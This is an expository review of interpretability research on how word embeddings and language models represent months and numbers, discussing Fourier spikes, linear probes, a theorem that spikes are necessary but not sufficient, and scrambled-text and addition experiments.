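Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, apply the argument about distances to words. They start from word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word from nothing but the frequency with which pairs of words occur near each other. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j occur together, and P_i and P_j their separate probabilities. Earlier work had shown that the vectors represent the strongest principal directions of a table with the entries

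M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i P_j)].

An entry is positive when two words occur together more often than by chance. Karkada and colleagues assume that the entry for a pair of months depends only on the interval between them. They found that this describes English Wikipedia well. Because the calendar also repeats, the principal directions among the months are waves.

An example shows that this is enough for a circle. Suppose a month's entry with itself is 3, with a neighbouring month 2, with a month two away 1, and with any other month 0. The constant for the wave with one cycle per year is 3 + 4 cos 30° + 2 cos 60° = 7.46, and the constant for two cycles is 4. Leaving out the overall average, the cosine and sine with one cycle per year hold 55% of the variance, and those with two cycles hold 30%. The first two principal components therefore place the twelve months evenly around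 a circle in calendar order, although the table contains no arithmetic.

In the Wikipedia data the association decays roughly exponentially with the interval. This lets Karkada and colleagues derive the strength of every wave with one free parameter, the rate of decay. They do the same for historical years, which don't wrap round. For these the theory predicts an open curve whose components are waves with a non-integer number of cycles, so any two components plotted against each other trace a Lissajous curve. The predicted shapes match the word vectors and the internal representations of language models well. For the 48 contiguous US states, a model in which co-occurrence depends only on the distance between two states predicts slow waves across the map, and these waves appear in the word vectors.

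The circle doesn't depend on months occurring together. Karkada and colleagues deleted all the month-month entries from a table of word co-occurrences in Wikipedia, covering 25,000 words, then built vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, though the plot omits May, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with December and "beach" with August. A handful of such words was enough to put the months in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The 144 deleted entries are also few compared with all the entries that vary with the season, so deleting them hardly changes the main directions.

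The theory covers word embedding models, and extending it to language models relies on the match between predicted and observed shapes. It convincingly explains why the circle exists, since it predicts the shape in advance and passes the deletion test. It also implies that a circle of months would appear in a model that never had to work out a date.

Similarity that falls off smoothly with distance favours slow waves, so it doesn't explain the spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in number vectors. Short periods need something in the text that distinguishes, for example, 20 from 19 and 21.

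### Spikes in every model and in plain counts

In *Convergent Evolution*, published in April 2026, Fu and colleagues looked for that source. They computed the summed spectrum of the number vectors for 0 to 999 in language models of very different designs, including the transformers GPT-2, Llama 3, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, non-transformers such as Mamba and xLSTM, and the older word embeddings GloVe and FastText. All of them had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10.

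Fu and colleagues counted how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in a large body of text and took the Fourier transform of the 1,000 counts. The result also had spikes, although no model had produced the counts. A spike at period 10 means that the average count differs between last digits. A model that had learned only how common each number is would have the same spikes.

To compare designs fairly, they trained their own models from scratch on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. The transformer and Gated DeltaNet each have about 320 million parameters. Gated DeltaNet belongs to a newer family of recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is the classic recurrent network from 1997. They then trained linear probes to predict the remainder of each number from its vector and scored them by Cohen's kappa, multiplied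 by 100 so 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Source of the vectors | Spikes at periods 2, 5, 10 | Kappa, n mod 2 | Kappa, n mod 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Yes | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | Yes | Chance | Chance |
| Plain counts | Yes | Chance | Chance |

The LSTM has more power than the transformer at period 10 and its harmonics, which are the shorter waves, such as those with periods 5 and 2, that also repeat every ten steps. Ranking the models by their spikes would put the LSTM first, even though the last digit can be read from the transformer's vectors 87% of the time. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembles that of the counts, and Fu and colleagues suspect that its number vectors hold little information beyond how common each number is.

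The failure depends on a detail of the design, not on size. An LSTM with 4 layers did no better than one with 12, but when Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, the probe's kappa rose to 85 for n mod 2 and 39 for n mod 10.

A linear probe can miss some of the information in the vectors because it has only a single linear step. The transformer's kappa for n mod 5 is only 63.5, although the last digit determines n mod 5. Reading the digit first and then reducing it modulo 5 would give a kappa of at least 83.

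### A spike that no threshold can use

Fu and colleagues prove in a two-part theorem that such failures can be arbitrarily bad. Φ_T is the total power at period T and its harmonics. If the N numbers are divided into T groups by their remainder modulo T, then with their scaling Φ_T/N equals the variance between the average vectors of the groups.

- If Φ_T is zero, no linear probe can predict n mod T better than chance.
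- For any T and however large a value of Φ_T, there are embeddings with at least that much power for which the best linear classifier is as close to chance as one likes.

They summarize this by calling spikes necessary but not sufficient.

A one-dimensional embedding of the numbers 0 to 999 shows how the second part works. Let e(n) = n + 2(n mod 2), which leaves even numbers unchanged and adds 2 to odd numbers. The embedded values begin 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6, 9.

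To find the power at period 2, we multiply the entries alternately by +1 and −1, add them up and square the total. The term n contributes −500 to the total and 2(n mod 2) contributes −1,000, which makes −1,500. At the neighbouring frequency, with 499 cycles instead of 500, n contributes about 500 in magnitude and 2(n mod 2) contributes nothing. The power at period 2 is therefore about (1,500/500)² = 9 times that of its neighbours, a clear spike.

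A threshold does barely better than chance at telling odd from even. The even numbers have the values 0, 2, 4, ..., 998 and the odd numbers have 3, 5, 7, ..., 1,001. Sorted by value, even and odd numbers alternate, except that the first two are even and the last two are odd. The best threshold lies between 2 and 3. It labels two numbers even, both correctly, and the other 998 odd, 500 of them correctly, for an accuracy of 502 out of 1,000, or 50.2%.

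The spike measures the difference between the two group averages, 499 and 502. That difference is real, but each group is spread over almost 1,000 units, and the variance between the averages is only 2.25 of a total of more than 83,000.

The direction of the spread matters as much as its size. Adding a second coordinate shows this.

| Embedding of n | Power at period 2, relative to its neighbours | Best linear accuracy for odd or even |
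|---|---|---|
| n + 2(n mod 2) | 9 | 50.2% |
| (n, n mod 2) | 2 | 100% |
| (n, 0.1 × (n mod 2)) | 1.01 | 100% |

In the second and third embeddings, a probe can read the answer from the second coordinate and ignore the first. The summed spectrum adds the power of all coordinates, so it doesn't show whether a periodic signal lies in a clean direction or along the direction of greatest spread. The LSTM and the transformer differ in the same way as the first two rows, with the larger spike in the vectors that the probe can't use.

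The third row also shows that the theorem's "necessary" condition is only some power at the period, not a visible spike. Any real embedding has some, even one made of noise. A model could separate odd and even numbers perfectly with a peak 1% above its neighbours, which no one would notice on a plot.

The first part of the theorem is also slightly too strong as stated, because it holds for the linear probes that Fu and colleagues train but not for every linear rule. Suppose the numbers 0 to 5 have the values −1, 1, −1, 1, 2 and −2. The even and odd numbers both average 0, so Φ_2 is zero, but the rule "positive means odd" is right for four of the six. Fu and colleagues' probes use logistic regression, which would not find this rule. When all the group averages coincide, its best fit gives every remainder the same probability.

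### Why the LSTM's spike is unreadable

For real vectors, Fu and colleagues measure separability with a ratio that Ronald Fisher introduced for classification in 1936. It is the variance between the group averages divided by the variance within the groups, measured along the direction that makes the ratio largest. The LSTM's ratio for n mod 10 is about a hundred times smaller than the transformer's, even though the LSTM's Φ_10 is larger.

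They also derive how precisely the power at a period determines this ratio. Given Φ_T and the smallest within-group variance along any direction, the ratio is known only to within a factor of (T − 1) times the condition number, which is the largest within-group variance divided by the smallest. The LSTM's condition number is 8,569, so with T = 10 the height of the spike determines the ratio only to within a factor of about 77,000. Residual connections lower the condition number to 1,048, which still leaves a factor of more than 9,000.

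The theorem concerns the best linear rule for all N numbers at once, while the probes learn a rule from 900 numbers and are tested on the other 100. The theorem's examples also have only one dimension. The trained models have 1,024 dimensions and only 1,000 numbers, so some linear rule would almost certainly label every number correctly, even with the LSTM's vectors. The probes fail because the rule they learn from the 900 doesn't carry over to the other 100. The theorem shows that a spike doesn't guarantee that a linear rule will work, but the Fisher ratio better explains why the LSTM's probes fail.

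### The same spikes after scrambling the text

If the spikes come from counts, they should remain when the text changes but the counts don't. Fu and colleagues tested this by using the same transformer design, optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights) and body of text throughout, and changing only what the model could learn about numbers from that text.

| What the model saw | Kappa, n mod 10 |
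|---|---|
| Original text | 85 |
| At most eight numbers within reach of one another | 77 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72 |
| At most two numbers within reach of one another | 53 |
| Only one number within reach | 45 |
| Text cut into windows of 2 tokens | 41 |
| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other documents | 29 |
| Every number replaced by a random draw with the overall frequencies | Chance |

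All eight models have nearly the same spectrum, with spikes at 2, 5 and 10.

The last row matters most. In that text, the number after "the year" or "costs $" is random and unrelated to the other numbers, so all the model can learn about a number is how common it is. The model still developed the spikes, so the counts of each number are enough to produce them. This probably happens because these models use the same table of vectors to read numbers and to predict them. To predict 100 more often than 101, the model has to give the two numbers different vectors, and the periodic pattern in the counts passes into the table.

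The other rows show where the last digit comes from. Replacing the numbers with a run taken from elsewhere keeps the typical sequences of numbers but breaks their connection with the surrounding words. This lowers kappa from 85 to 29. Keeping the words but isolating each number lowers it to 45. The surrounding words, the other numbers and the length of the context all contribute, and the loss is gradual.

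The scrambled-text experiment shows that a spike alone isn't evidence of anything more than a count. On their project page, Fu and colleagues call spikes "a weak diagnostic" for this reason. But the spikes in an ordinary language model may not come only from counts. A model trained on the original text has vectors that separate the last digits well, and such vectors would produce spikes by themselves.

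The optimizer also changes the probe results but leaves the spectra almost the same. The transformer's kappa for n mod 10 was 85 with Muon and 72 with the more common AdamW. Mamba-2, another recurrent design, scored 77 with Muon and 80 with AdamW. Word2vec vectors from the same text scored 29.

Every model scored near chance on remainders that can't be computed from a number's last few digits. The original transformer scored 35 for n mod 4, which depends only on the last two digits, but close to 0 for n mod 3, 7 and 9.

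### Learning the periods from addition

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition problems, which removes the influence of ordinary text. The results depended on how the model split up the numbers.

In one task, the models added numbers of up to nine digits, which they read as three-digit tokens. If the last tokens are 700 and 600, the last token of the answer is 300, and 1 carries over to the next token. Each token of the answer is therefore a sum modulo 1,000, with or without a carry. The models developed sharp spikes, and probes for n mod 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect under both optimizers. A circular probe, which has to place the ten possible last digits at different angles in a plane, was right for 84% of the numbers.

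In the other task, the numbers and their sum were at most 999, so each was a single token and no sum wrapped around. There are about 500,000 such sums. With Muon, the spectrum had peaks, but at periods that didn't match any remainder, and the probes stayed near chance. With AdamW, one run grokked and the other never generalized. The circular probe reached 11% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

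Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to the constraint that each task imposes. If no sum exceeds 999, addition modulo 1,000 and addition modulo 1,111 give the same examples, so nothing favours periods that divide 1,000. This explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the probe is a weaker test, because a network could add these numbers on circles with a period of 1,111 and a probe for n mod 10 would find nothing.

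They checked the dependence on the number system by training on six-digit sums in other bases.

| Base | Remainders with perfect probes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2, 5, 10 |
| 15 | 3, 5, 15 |
| 16 | None |

In base 16, the peaks were at arbitrary frequencies. Fu and colleagues point to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, since 10 and 15 are each the product of two numbers greater than 1 with no common factor, and 16 is not. McCracken and colleagues had found that small networks tend to learn frequencies that share a factor with the modulus, which for base 16 would suggest periods of 2, 4 and 8. The base-16 result doesn't fit that pattern, and no experiment has yet tested why.

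### Which earlier claims depended on spectra

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu and colleagues write that several studies "inspected Fourier spectra and concluded that models have learned modular structure", naming Nanda and colleagues' 2023 paper and Zhou and colleagues' 2024 paper. All four researchers who wrote the 2024 paper also wrote *Convergent Evolution*, with one other co-author, so they are partly criticizing their own work. The criticism is more justified for one paper than for the other, and for some claims within each paper than for others.

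| Earlier claim | Evidence for it | Does the charge apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues: the network represents numbers by a few waves | Spectrum of the embedding | No |
| Nanda and colleagues: the answer comes from waves in a + b at five frequencies | Output weights and ablations | No |
| Zhou and colleagues: pretraining gives GPT-2-XL periodic number vectors | Spectrum of the embedding | Yes, if "periodic" means more than a spike |
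| Zhou and colleagues: MLPs estimate the size of a sum and attention mainly computes remainders | Filters applied to the layers' outputs | No |
| Zhou and colleagues: the periodic features in pretrained vectors help a model learn to add | Replacing the whole embedding | Partly |

The charge fails for the modular addition network. Its training data are a random 30% of the pairs, so the numbers occur about equally often and their counts have a flat spectrum. There is no text that could introduce spikes into the embedding, and a random embedding would not have them either. Nanda and colleagues also treated the spectrum as suggestive and based their main claim on ablations.

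The test that Fu and colleagues recommend cannot be applied to that network. It checks whether the vectors separate the numbers by their remainder modulo T, where T divides the number of inputs. There are 113 inputs, and 113 is prime, so T could only be 1 or 113. A probe for odd and even numbers would fail on an embedding with circles at frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, even though the network uses those circles to add perfectly.

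The criticism does have a parallel in the 2023 results, where the output never used the spike at frequency 31. A probe on the embedding could not have shown that the spike was unused.

The spectra that Zhou and colleagues published for GPT-2-XL are more open to this objection. A model that had learned only the counts would have spikes at the same periods, so these plots alone don't show that the model learned anything about remainders in pretraining. The conclusion was probably right, though. Fu and colleagues found nearly perfect probes for n mod 2, 5 and 10 in pretrained models with between 124 million and 671 billion parameters, a range that includes GPT-2-XL. The filter experiments also remain valid, because they changed the layers' outputs and measured the damage.

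The claim about learning to add is harder to judge, because Zhou and colleagues replaced the whole embedding. Fu and colleagues provide a better comparison. They took two of their models, one that had seen the original text and one that had seen random numbers, and trained both further on sums of six-digit and nine-digit numbers. Both started with the spikes, but the model that had seen the original text learned to add markedly faster, so the spikes don't explain the difference. The comparison also doesn't show that the better-separated vectors were responsible, because the two models' other layers had learned from different text too.

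### From readable to used

*Convergent Evolution* describes vectors that pass the probe test as having "functional" structure. The probes don't establish this, because the model may never read the last digit from the vector. Testing whether it does would require removing the directions the probe uses and checking whether the model's arithmetic gets worse, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did for the helix in GPT-J.

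The distinction matters for the circle of months. Feucht and colleagues recovered this circle in Llama 3.1 8B with circular probes at the position of the month's name, in successive layers. The circle would therefore pass a stricter test than a spectrum, even though Llama adds the months as ordinary numbers.

The evidence that the model uses the decimal waves is stronger, because its answers to calendar questions shifted when Feucht and colleagues altered those waves. The frequency of numbers in text could explain why a vector contains a wave, but not why altering that wave changes an answer from July to June.

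A model doesn't always use a signal in its answer, even when it can use that signal in another task. Llama answers 82% of the month questions correctly when the interval is at most a year, and does worse when the answer passes December. Feucht and colleagues took questions that it got wrong, such as which month comes twenty months after October, and moved the signal from them into an addition prompt. In 63% of these cases, the model gave the correct sum, which is 30 in this example.
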